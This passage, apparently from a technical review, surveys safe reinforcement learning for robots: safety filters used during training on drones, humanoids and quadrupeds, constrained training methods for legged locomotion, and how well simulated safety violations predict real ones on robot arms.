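*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much of this loss better training can recover. The experiments used a Crazyflie, a palm-sized four-rotor drone, first in simulation and then in flight. The policy was trained with PPO to follow a figure of eight, and a predictive filter enforced limits on position, speed and tilt. The ends of the figure lay outside the permitted area, so following it perfectly would have broken the position limits.

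The team tried three changes to training, separately and in every combination:

- The filter checks every action during training, as it will afterwards.
- The reward for each step drops by $\alpha\,\|u_{\text{policy}} - u_{\text{filter}}\|^2$, where $u_{\text{filter}}$ is the corrected action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Large corrections therefore cost much more than small ones.
- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. Being inside the limits is not enough for this, because a drone may already be flying too fast to stop.

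When the filter corrects an action, PPO records the action originally proposed with the outcome of the corrected one. Daneshmand and colleagues consider this kind of relabelling unsound for PPO. Their objection is weaker if the filter stays on permanently, because the same proposal will then lead to the same correction in use, but it remains serious if the policy must later work without the filter.

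### What changed in simulation

In the main simulation, the drone had five seconds to complete the figure and could earn at most 250 points. The team trained each version five times and tested it from 100 safe starting states. The table compares standard training with training that includes all three changes. The second column shows standard training with a penalty of 0.1 for each step outside the limits, the best penalty the team tried.

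| Measure | Standard, no penalty | Standard, penalty 0.1 | All changes, $\alpha = 1$ | All changes, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, filter on | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Return, filter off | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
| Rate of change of commands, filter on | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Training steps outside the limits | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

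The standard policy scored about 22 points lower with the filter than without it. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the filter kept the drone away from the ends of the figure. But with the same filter, the policy trained with all three changes scored 14 points higher than the standard one, so most of the loss came from the mismatch.

A fixed penalty recovered 10 of those 14 points without any filter during training. The remaining 4 points are small compared with the variation between tests, which had a standard deviation of about 14. The penalty also gave smoother flight than the filter-trained policy with the highest return. Raising $\alpha$ made the commands smoother but eventually lowered the return. Having the filter consider the policy's next two actions instead of one during tests also reduced chattering for every policy.

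The bigger gains were in training. With all three changes, the drone almost never broke the limits while learning. It reached 80 per cent of its final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training without a penalty needed, and passed 200 points in 40 per cent of the steps. Compared with the fastest-learning penalised version, the quickest filtered version needed a seventh of the steps to reach 80 per cent of its final return and about 56 per cent of the steps to pass 200 points. Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation did not converge on these tasks.

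Filtering the actions removed nearly all violations, especially when episodes also began in safe states. Penalising the filter's corrections reduced violations and made the commands smoother. Safe starts greatly sped up learning, because the drone no longer spent time on episodes that were bound to fail. Training on hardware may already have part of this benefit, since a real drone would normally start from a hover rather than from a random state at high speed.

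The filter made each step take five times as long to compute. Training with it still reached 80 per cent of the final return in about half the computing time of standard training, but took twice as long to reach 200 points. The extra computation would matter less on a physical drone. A drone that receives 50 commands per second has 20 milliseconds between them, which is enough time for the filter to run while the drone moves, so training in fewer steps would take fewer robot-hours.

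The policy with the highest return depended heavily on its filter and scored only 31 points with it off. Penalizing the filter's corrections more strongly during training prevented this drop, but every policy still broke the limits without the filter, even those trained with the strongest penalties. The filter must therefore remain a permanent part of the controller, as Alshiekh and colleagues had concluded for shields.

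### What changed in flight

For the flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more realistic simulator, with random variations in the physics and added noise. They then flew each version five times on a real Crazyflie, with the filter on and no further learning during flight. The drone had 15 seconds to complete the figure twice and could earn at most 375 points.

| Training | Return in flight | Rate of change of commands in flight | Simulated training steps outside the limits |
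|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Standard, penalty 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| All changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| All changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| All changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The best filter-trained policy earned 20 per cent more reward in flight than the unpenalised standard policy, which is good evidence that the mismatch also matters on a real robot. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also report commands that changed up to 35 per cent less, but that was the version with $\alpha = 10$. In the version with the highest return, commands changed 16 per cent less.

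The penalised standard policy again came close to the best filter-trained policy, which earned only 1.4 per cent more reward and had noticeably jerkier commands. An engineer who can train safely in a simulator and has time to tune a penalty may therefore gain little in final performance from training with the filter.

The results provide more evidence about performance than about safety in flight. The team did not report how often the drone left its limits in flight, or how the policies performed in flight without the filter. The team needed soft limits for successful flights. The filter's model was also less accurate on the real drone than in the first simulation. Because of outliers, the team based the safety margin on the average error plus three standard deviations, 0.0515, although the largest measured error was 0.1267.

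### Whether a filter slows learning

By contrast, Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, found that training with the filter typically took longer, though they do not say by how much. They found that training without the filter and adding it later was easier and converged more reliably. They also taught a drone to fly a figure of eight, but with three spherical obstacles on or near the path, and their filter was based on a control barrier function.

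In Qi and colleagues' study, the unfiltered policy trained on an empty course and only had to learn to follow the path, while the filtered policy also had to cope with detours around obstacles. In the Crazyflie simulation, both policies had to follow the same figure. The standard policy trained without a penalty had nothing to keep it within the limits and spent most of its training outside them, while the filter and the safe starts kept the other policy almost entirely inside. Filtering can therefore speed up learning when it keeps the robot practising where it will later have to fly, but can slow learning when it adds detours to the task.

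A drifting car benefited in the same way as the Crazyflie. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that the policy converged faster and earned a higher average reward when trained with a predictive filter. At first, the filter heavily changed the curves the policy proposed, and the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early. Later, the policy proposed smoother curves and needed fewer corrections.

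The policies that Qi and colleagues trained with the filter took longer to train, but they had no collisions during training, and in simulated tests they flew closer to the intended path than policies that received the filter only after training. Once Qi and colleagues excluded outliers, both kinds avoided collisions in 20 simulated tests, while a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier averaged two collisions, or seven with disturbances. Excluding outliers is questionable in a safety test, because rare collisions are what the test is meant to detect. A real Crazyflie also completed the course with each kind of filtered policy, even in wind from a fan, but these flights were demonstrations without measured results.

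*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a perfect filter does not prevent a learner from finding the best safe policy. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. It therefore never alters the best safe policy, and no filtered policy can do better, because every action that comes out of the filter is safe. The theorem concerns the best result that unlimited training could reach. Real filters also block some safe actions, because their models are uncertain, and those actions may include good ones.

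### A learned filter on a humanoid

Predictive filters need a model of the robot and have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is hard for a humanoid with dozens of joints. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace both with neural networks. A safety critic estimates $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst harm that will still happen after action $a$ if the robot then does all it can to avoid it. A positive value means that the robot can no longer prevent a violation. A second network corrects the proposed action, and its training minimises

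$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{policy}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\bigr)$$

where $a_{\text{policy}}$ is the proposed action, $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the corrected one, $\lambda$ is a large weight and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second pushes actions towards safety. When no safe action exists, an ordinary filter has no solution, but this one still favours the least harmful action. The task policy trains through the filter using only the task reward.

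To test whether that last step matters, Zhang and colleagues also trained the task policy without the filter's corrections. In a simulated driving task, its average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. In a simpler task, moving a point along a line, the return fell much less, from −220.6 to −230.5. They suggest that safety suffered because the unfiltered policy produced more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made it harder to learn a good filter. A new policy trained with the finished filter did almost as well as the original in both tasks, so one filter can serve several policies.

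For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues instead compared FAITH in simulation with a finished walking policy, both with and without a simple control-barrier filter. The robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, had to walk without entering zones that represented people. FAITH was safe in 99.95 per cent of runs and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. At its best setting, the added filter was safe in 99.71 per cent of runs, with practically the same return. Over 4,096 runs, that is about 2 violations for FAITH and 12 for the added filter. The difference may matter near people, but adding a filter late barely reduced performance on this task.

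In runs that began with a push, the simulated robot stayed safe 85.5 per cent of the time with FAITH and 84.5 per cent with the best added filter, a gap that chance could explain. FAITH's return was about 30 per cent lower because the robot gave up its balance to fall away from the protected zone. Falling did not count as a violation in this experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical G1, using boxes in place of a person. After a light push the robot kept its balance, and after a harder one it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. These demonstrations show that the controller can run on hardware, but they included no safety statistics and no comparison with a filter added later.

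### A contest against policies that got the filter late

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly, using a game for four-legged robots. In the symmetric version, two simulated Unitree Go2 robots race to each other's end of a small field. In the other version, one attacks and one defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

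Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The task policies then learn the game with this filter on, and it stays on during matches. For comparison, the team trained policies with four other safety methods and entered each in the tournament twice, once alone and once with S2C's filter added. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage without the filter, then with it.

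| Training | Wins, attack and defence | Safe runs, attack and defence | Wins, symmetric | Safe runs, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1, 46.0 | 69.7, 69.1 | 56.0, 51.3 | 84.2, 87.6 |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4, 41.6 | 68.9, 76.6 | 52.8, 53.5 | 75.9, 89.2 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 22.3, 30.6 | 46.9, 71.4 | 37.6, 40.5 | 65.3, 84.3 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 63.0, 49.5 | 67.6, 75.7 | 37.2, 44.6 | 69.1, 91.5 |
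| S2C, filter always on | 77.5 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 90.0 |

In the attack-and-defence game, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four policies by between 10 and 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that such policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, and the frequent corrections make them play worse. In the symmetric game, the filter barely changed win rates but made the robots much safer. With the filter, the policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier was slightly safer than S2C but won far fewer games, so S2C's success in that game came from better play as well as fewer violations. S2C's robots learned feints and abrupt turns earlier in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the filter braking or steadying the robot whenever it came close to danger.

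The attack and defence results also show that a filter can protect less well when it is added only after training. With the same filter, S2C was safe in 88 per cent of runs, but the other policies were safe in only 69 to 77 per cent. A likely reason is that the filter is imperfect, and a policy that keeps steering into borderline situations gives it more chances to fail.

In the physical test, a Go2 robot played attack and defence against a person, ten times in each role. S2C succeeded in 7 attacks and 7 defences, and was safe in 8 attacks and 9 defences. The best alternative, the policy whose training episodes ended at a violation, succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences, and was safe in 6 attacks and 8 defences. These differences could be due to chance, although the person reached higher peak speeds against S2C, which suggests that S2C faced harder opposition. The policy trained by constrained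 policy optimisation lost all ten defences. It was safe in all of them because it crossed the field without challenging the attacker.

On the physical robot, the alternatives all played without the filter. Of these hardware experiments, therefore, only the Crazyflie flights measure what a robot gains from training with its filter rather than having it added afterwards.

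## Controllers trained in simulation under constraints

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, consider safe exploration unimportant for robots that learn in a simulator, because falls there do no damage. They and several other teams still train legged robots under constraints, both because the finished policy will run on physical motors, which have limits, and because a limit on torque or joint speed is easier to write down than the long list of penalties that engineers otherwise need.

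### Thousands of robots at once

Most legged robots now learn to walk in simulators that run thousands of copies of the robot in parallel on a graphics processor. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) used 4,096 copies of Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints. Each copy ran for 24 time steps, PPO updated their shared policy, and the cycle repeated 2,000 times. This took about an hour and produced almost 200 million time steps. A physical robot running at 50 time steps per second would need 45 days of continuous walking to collect as many.

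Engineers prepare the policy for the physical robot by varying friction, motor response, sensor noise and delays from one simulated trial to the next. The policy therefore has to work across a range of values, which engineers hope includes the real ones.

Varying the simulator's physics does not add a penalty for wear. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) warn that a learner trained only to maximise reward often switches its motors rapidly between extremes. This "bang-bang control" may earn the highest reward in a simulator, but it can waste energy and wear out parts on a physical robot.

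The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour. The reward becomes a weighted sum, $r = \sum_n w_n r_n$, and someone has to choose every weight $w_n$ by hand. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) lists a typical set. At each step the robot earns up to 1 point for moving at the commanded speed, given by $e^{-2x^2}$, where $x$ is the error in metres per second. It loses 0.1 times the square of any excess joint speed, 0.01 times the square of any excess torque and 10 times the square of any excess joint angle, along with several other penalties.

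Suppose the robot could reduce its speed error from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second by driving one joint 1 radian per second over its limit. Its reward for speed would rise by 0.23, from 0.61 to 0.84, and the penalty would be only 0.1, so training would favour breaking the limit. A penalty weight of 0.3 would reverse this, but it would also change the balance with every other term and might prevent the robot from walking fast. Kim and colleagues count between 6 and 14 reward terms in five earlier walking controllers and say that designing and tuning them often takes several months.

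### Constrained algorithms against PPO

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared several constrained algorithms with PPO on a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot. The robot had to walk on flat ground without moving any joint faster than 6 radians per second. PPO ran with no penalty for exceeding this limit.

One of the constrained algorithms, penalised PPO (P3O), maximises

$$J(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

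where $J$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost, $d$ the limit and $\kappa$ a fixed weight. The penalty disappears once the policy is within its limit. In this experiment the limit was zero, so P3O came close to an ordinary fixed penalty for each violation, and its results show what happens as the weight goes up.

| Algorithm and setting | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
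| PPO, no penalty | 24.96 | 533 |
| P3O, $\kappa = 1$ | 25.23 | 62 |
| P3O, $\kappa = 10$ | 25.19 | 5.2 |
| P3O, $\kappa = 120$ | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| Normalised P3O, $\kappa = 1$ | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| Lagrangian PPO, first attempt | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| Lagrangian PPO, fifth attempt | 23.68 | 0.99 |

A weight of 10 reduced violations by 99 per cent without lowering the reward. The unconstrained robot apparently exceeded its joint limit because nothing discouraged it, not because it walked better that way. Removing most of the remaining five violations per episode lowered the reward by about 4 per cent, which is within the variation between episodes.

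Lee and colleagues developed the normalised version of P3O themselves. PPO rates each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Normalised P3O calculates separate advantages for reward and cost, then rescales both to the same spread, so a weight of 1 gives them equal importance whatever their units. Normalised P3O worked at the first attempt, while ordinary P3O needed five attempts to get below one violation per episode.

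The Lagrangian method had trouble with a limit of zero. Its multiplier falls only when cost is below the limit, and cost cannot be below zero, so the multiplier could only rise. In the first attempt, the robot committed almost no violations and earned almost no reward. Lee and colleagues had to search for a suitable starting value, the kind of tuning the multiplier should have made unnecessary.

PPO normally includes penalties, so leaving them out made the comparison easier for the constrained algorithms. Lee and colleagues gave PPO the usual hand-weighted penalties in their experiments on a physical four-legged robot with wheels for feet. Both policies had to cross a block 20 centimetres high at 1 metre per second and walk sideways at full speed. They conclude that constraints led to fewer violations and reduced operating errors. This result is more relevant to an engineer who already uses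 penalties, but the thousandfold reduction in the table does not apply to it.

### Eleven limits and three rewards

To reduce the engineer's work, Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for following commands, saving torque and moving smoothly. They turned everything else into 11 constraints, such as limits on joint angles, body tilt, foot slip and the timing of steps.

Their algorithm keeps the policy within its limits with a logarithmic barrier:

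$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\bigl(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\bigr)$$

Here $d_k - J_{C_k}$ is the remaining margin under limit $k$, and $t$ sets how sharply the barrier rises. The push away from a limit is inversely proportional to the margin, so it is a hundred times stronger at a margin of 0.01 than at 1.

The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the method cannot start from a policy that breaks its limits, as every untrained policy does. Kim and colleagues solve this with temporary limits. If the final limit is 0.025 and the untrained robot's cost is 0.4, the algorithm sets the first limit at 0.4005, just above the current cost. Each time the cost falls, the algorithm lowers the temporary limit, until it reaches 0.025.

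The team trained seven simulated robots, from an 11-kilogram four-legged machine to Atlas, a 135-kilogram humanoid. They changed only one of the three reward weights between robots. The limits on joint speed and torque came automatically from each robot's description file, and the team scaled other limits, such as foot height, to body size. By contrast, the 12-term reward they built for comparison took laborious tuning for a single robot, Raibo.

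Constraints still required some trial and error. Kim and colleagues set the limits on body wobble and foot slip after looking at logs from training. But a limit of 0.2 metres per second on foot slip has a physical meaning, while a slip penalty's weight of 0.2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the other weights. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues measured how many hours of work constraints saved.

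Kim and colleagues also checked some of the limits on the physical robot, Raibo, by recording about 25 minutes of sensor data while it walked outdoors. The table lists these results alongside the simulated ones. Each figure is the share of time a joint spent outside its permitted range, averaged over all joints.

| Quantity | Simulation | Outdoors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
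| Joint speed | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Joint torque | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Raibo stayed well within all three limits. Its outdoor torque figure of 0.2 per cent still means that each joint exceeded its permitted torque for an average of three seconds during the walk, but a motor can probably tolerate that.

### Constraints as Terminations

Both approaches need extra networks to predict cost and extra terms in the training objective. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted something an engineer could add to PPO in a few lines of code. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, penalizes a violation by taking away part of the reward the robot could still earn.

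At each step, the algorithm measures how far the robot exceeds each limit and calculates

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\min\Bigl(1,\; \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Bigr)$$

where $c_i^+$ is the excess over limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest value that this constraint can contribute. The algorithm then multiplies the reward for this step and all later steps by $1-\delta$.

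Formally, $\delta$ is the probability that the episode ends at this step. The algorithm multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$, the probability that the episode continues, rather than ending the episode at random. The simulated robot keeps walking after a violation, so it can learn how to get back within its limits, which it could not do if every violation stopped the trial.

Solo-12 should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque at any joint. Suppose a knee applies 3.5, the largest recent excess is 2 newton-metres, and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta$ is $0.25 \times 0.5/2$, or about 0.06, and the robot loses 6 per cent of its future reward. If this happens for ten steps in a row, it loses almost half. As training reduces the violations, the same excess reduces the reward more. Once the largest recent excess is 0.5 newton-metres, a knee torque of 3.5 newton-metres gives a $\delta$ of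 0.25.

Because the penalty is a fraction of future reward, designers don't have to weigh torque in newton-metres against reward for walking speed. The method requires rewards that are never negative. If future rewards were negative, cutting them off would raise the robot's total reward, so it would learn to violate its limits.

Chane-Sane and colleagues divided their more than 60 constraints into hard and soft ones. For hard constraints, such as keeping the knees and body off the ground, $p^{\max}$ was 1, so a violation could remove the whole future reward. For soft ones, including torque, $p^{\max}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The simulated robot learned nothing and earned no reward when the team made every constraint hard, or when any violation ended the reward. A likely reason is that an untrained robot is always violating some constraint, so it never receives a reward signal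 it could learn from.

In simulation on flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time with Constraints as Terminations and 8 per cent of the time with normalised P3O. It also followed commands better with Constraints as Terminations, with a reward of 683 against 593. Each figure is an average over four training runs. The team had to write their own version of normalised P3O for a problem with far more constraints than Lee and colleagues' test, and this version converged only after they turned two of the constraints back into rewards.

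They then tested the policies on a physical Solo-12, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles: stairs climbed forwards, stairs climbed sideways, a slope, and a platform about as high as the robot's body. One version rewarded following commands, and another made it an additional constraint. A third also rewarded following commands but required a tidy walking style everywhere, not only on flat ground.

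| Version | Success, all obstacles | Success, sideways stairs | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands as a reward | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Commands as a constraint | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Walking style always enforced | 34.4% | 40.0% | 3.7% |

The robot often stood still instead of climbing the stairs sideways when following commands was only a reward. Making it a constraint turned standing still into a violation, so the robot climbed more often but also exceeded its torque limit more than three times as much. Constraints conflict with one another just as reward terms do. The version with the strict walking style was worst in both respects, because a robot cannot climb onto a platform while keeping its body level.

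The robot stayed within its torque limit on hardware almost as reliably as it had in simulation, even though the obstacles were much harder than flat ground. But Chane-Sane and colleagues did not train a policy with PPO and ordinary penalties, so their experiment cannot show whether well-tuned penalties would have done as well. Researchers have since compared the method on hardware with a filter that corrects the robot's actions as it moves.

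### Constraints as Rewards

If commands can be a constraint, the whole task can be too. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. They described this task with five kinds of constraint:

- at the last step, every leg is within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of its target position;
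- the robot never falls over;
- its body never touches the floor;
- no hip joint turns faster than 2 radians per second;
- at the last step, the body is level to within about half a degree.

For each constraint $m$, a function $g_m$ is negative when the robot violates it. With the reward set to zero, the Lagrangian method has only the constraints left to work on:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_m \lambda_m G_m(\pi)$$

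Here $G_m$ is the expected discounted total of $g_m$ over an episode. The expression has the same form as a hand-weighted reward, with the multipliers $\lambda_m$ in place of the weights. The multipliers all start at zero, and the algorithm adjusts them by the usual rule.

The multipliers changed during training much as an engineer might have changed the weights. The multiplier for falling soon levelled off because the robot learned early not to fall. The one for keeping the body level rose until about the middle of training, then decreased once the robot had learned to finish level. Those for the final pose, floor contact and leg speed kept rising. The multipliers for floor contact and leg speed could not decrease because their limits were zero violations. The same was true of Lee and colleagues' Lagrangian PPO, but here the robot still learned the task.

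Ishihara and colleagues also added the constraints one at a time. In the table, a pose score of 1 is perfect, and each row is an average over ten simulated attempts.

| Constraints in training | Pose score | Floor contact | Top joint speed (rad/s) | Final roll and pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pose, no falls | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9°, 5.7° |
| + no floor contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9°, 3.8° |
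| + limit on leg speed | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8°, 4.7° |
| + level body | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06°, 0.06° |

Requiring the robot to keep its body off the floor nearly tripled the speed at which it swung its legs. A constraint can thus create an unforeseen hazard, and the team needed another constraint to remove this one. With all five kinds of constraint in place, the pose score was only 3 per cent lower than with two.

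Ishihara and colleagues compared their method with hand-made rewards in simulation. None of the five reward functions they wrote got the robot into the upright pose, but a version of their method with only the pose and fall constraints did. They do not claim that every reward function would fail. All five designs used the same penalty of 1 for falling, so an engineer with a few weeks for tuning might have found one that worked.

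Constraints as Terminations also failed on this task, probably because it works by removing future reward. A constraint on the final pose applies only at the last step, when almost no future reward is left to remove. In support of this explanation, the method also failed on a simple simulated pendulum when the constraint applied only at the last step. Constraints as Terminations therefore suits limits that apply throughout a walk, while Constraints as Rewards suits a goal that the robot must reach at the end. Ishihara and colleagues add that their method, Constraints as Rewards, may not suit tasks with an open-ended goal, such as walking as fast as possible.

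Without further training, the policy stood the physical Tachyon 3 up from all 19 starting poses, including nine harder ones with the legs extended. The team did not run any other policy on the hardware for comparison.

The approach has since reached humanoids. *ECO* (2026), for example, applies a constraint to the energy that a humanoid uses in walking.

### Does a safe record in simulation carry over?

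All of these methods learn from violations that the simulator detects, so they can protect a physical robot only if simulated and real violations happen in similar circumstances. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on robot arms with three vision-language-action models (VLAs). These are large pre-trained policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

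In one task, a Franka arm had to pick an object out of a crowd of tableware, and in the other it had to open a drawer. Dropping or knocking over any object counted as a violation in both. Each model attempted each task in its familiar scene and in changed scenes, where the target had a new colour or the objects stood in different places. Each of the twelve combinations of model, task and scene had 30 trials in simulation and 30 on a physical arm.

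Success rates in simulation and on the physical arm had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Violation rates had almost no correlation (0.09).

| Task and scene | Violations in simulation | Violations on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tableware, familiar | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Tableware, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer, familiar | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
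| Drawer, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

Overall, 13 per cent of the simulated trials and 34 per cent of the physical ones included a violation. The tableware task had no violations in simulation, but in the changed scenes the physical arm dropped or toppled something in more than half the trials. The best model, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 27 of its 30 physical trials there, compared with 18 in simulation, but it broke the safety rule in 14 of those 27 successes. In the drawer task, changing the scene reduced violations in simulation but increased them on the physical arm.

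Even in the familiar drawer scene, where the totals were similar, the counts for individual models differed between simulation and the physical arm. The three models had 6, 9 and 12 violations in simulation and 4, 4 and 21 on the physical arm.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. A program with access to every object's exact position judged the simulated trials, while a human operator judged the physical ones and may have been stricter. The correlations are also based on only twelve points. If those points were independent, the rough 95 per cent intervals would be −0.5 to 0.6 for violations and 0.7 to 0.97 for success. The true correlation for violations could therefore be moderate, but it is very likely weaker than the one for success.

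Simulation was still useful for ranking the models. The three models ranked in the same order in simulation as on the physical arm, in every task and scene, when compared by the share of trials that were both successful and free of violations. However, this measure depends heavily on how capable each model is. When Peng and colleagues ranked the models by violations alone, the order in simulation matched the order on the physical arm in only two of six cases.

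The models had learned by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning or constraints. The experiment therefore measures how well a simulator detects danger, not how well constrained training works. But constrained training depends on that detection even more than evaluation does. If a Lagrangian method had trained one of these models further on the simulated tableware task, it would have recorded no unsafe events, its multiplier would have stayed at zero, and the model would have learned nothing about the accidents that happened on the physical arm.

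The walking robots' controllers transferred better, probably because their constraints concerned the robots' own bodies. A simulator can calculate the torque in a knee quite accurately, and sensors on the physical robot can check it. But whether a cup tips over depends on its weight, its friction with the table and a few millimetres in the position of the gripper. A team that trains in simulation can have some confidence that limits on torque, joint speed and joint angle will hold on the physical robot, though it should still confirm this with a short recording, as Kim and colleagues did. For collisions and dropped objects, it needs to count violations on the physical robot, including in scenes that differ from those used in training.

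## What training on a real robot costs

A simulator can fail to predict most of the cups a robot arm will knock over, so a team that wants to prevent such accidents has to spend time on the physical robot. While the robot trains, a person usually supervises it and puts objects back, and parts wear out or break. Before training starts, someone has to record demonstrations, collect examples of failures or build a simulator. A safety method can reduce the damage and extra work that accidents cause, but it usually adds to the preparation.

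### Hours, resets and wear

In 2020, Ibarz and colleagues reported that robots could learn simple manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or stacking Lego bricks, in two to four hours of interaction. One Lego task took a little over two hours with an algorithm that learned without a model of the robot's movements, while a comparable task took about ten minutes with one that learned such a model. But the faster algorithm's training time typically grew in proportion to the number of starting positions.

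Training times are similar today, though the tasks are harder. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reports training times of 1 to 2.5 hours for HIL-SERL, on tasks that include assembling a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm for about three hours to pick up an object and insert it into a rotating slot. Their method, TIGER, first trains a policy to imitate demonstrations, then rewards the robot for moving towards the positions that this policy predicts.

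These figures leave out much of the human work. With TIGER, the arm learned a simpler task, picking up a block, in about 8,000 steps. Each attempt lasted at most 100 steps, and a person repositioned the block after every attempt, so learning took at least 80 manual resets. Learning to open a drawer took about 7,000 steps, and someone had to close the drawer at least 70 times.

Some laboratories have designed the workspace so that nobody has to reset it. Ibarz and colleagues describe a robot that collected data unattended by pushing objects in a bin, whose tilted edges kept them from falling out. Another robot held a shape-sorting cube in its left hand and repositioned it before each attempt to insert a block with its right. The seven grasping arms in the same review also worked over bins, and one operator oversaw all seven. These arrangements are specific to the task, and they are harder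 to devise for a robot that wipes a whiteboard, because someone has to draw on the board again.

Wear and breakage are harder to price. In one of the few documented examples, Ibarz and colleagues saw gripper fingers wear down within 800 grasps. The three-hour sessions in the USB experiment had room for up to 900 attempts of 12 seconds each. Shithil and Liu counted the unsafe events in those sessions but did not report what the events damaged or what the repairs cost.

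### Learning safe movements before the task

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) reduced both training time and accidents by having the robot learn to move in a crude simulator before it learned any task on hardware. The robot, a Tiago, has two arms on a wheeled base. A policy that controls it directly has to choose 17 numbers ten times a second: three for the base, two for the head camera and six for each hand. Random choices rarely accomplish anything and can easily lead to a collision.

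In the simulator, the team trained a decoder, a network that turns a short code into five seconds of movement. Each entry in the code should control one aspect of the scene, such as the position of the base or contact with the whiteboard. The decoder's training maximises

$$\sum_i \Bigl[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \Bigr]$$

where $Z^i$ is entry $i$ of the code, $S^i$ is the aspect it should control and $S^{\neg i}$ is everything else. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If an entry should control the base, for example, the decoder earns reward when the base's position reveals the value of that entry. It loses a smaller amount when the arms or the camera reveal it too, since $\lambda$ is small, for instance 0.1.

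This objective alone would favour any distinctive movement, including a crash. Hu and colleagues therefore add a safety term at every step:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = -0.01\,\|a\|^2 - 0.1\,\|a - a_{\text{prev}}\|^2 - 0.2\,c - 0.05\,f$$

Here $a$ is the robot's current command, $a_{\text{prev}}$ is its previous command, $c$ is 1 during a collision, and $f$ is 1 when the force on the robot is excessive. If one of the 17 numbers jumps from 0 to 1, the reward falls by 0.11, about half the penalty for a collision.

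On the physical robot, the decoder stayed fixed, and a new policy learned only which of 1,024 possible codes to choose. The robot trained for 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps, per task. Each code lasted 50 steps, so the policy made only about 600 choices per task.

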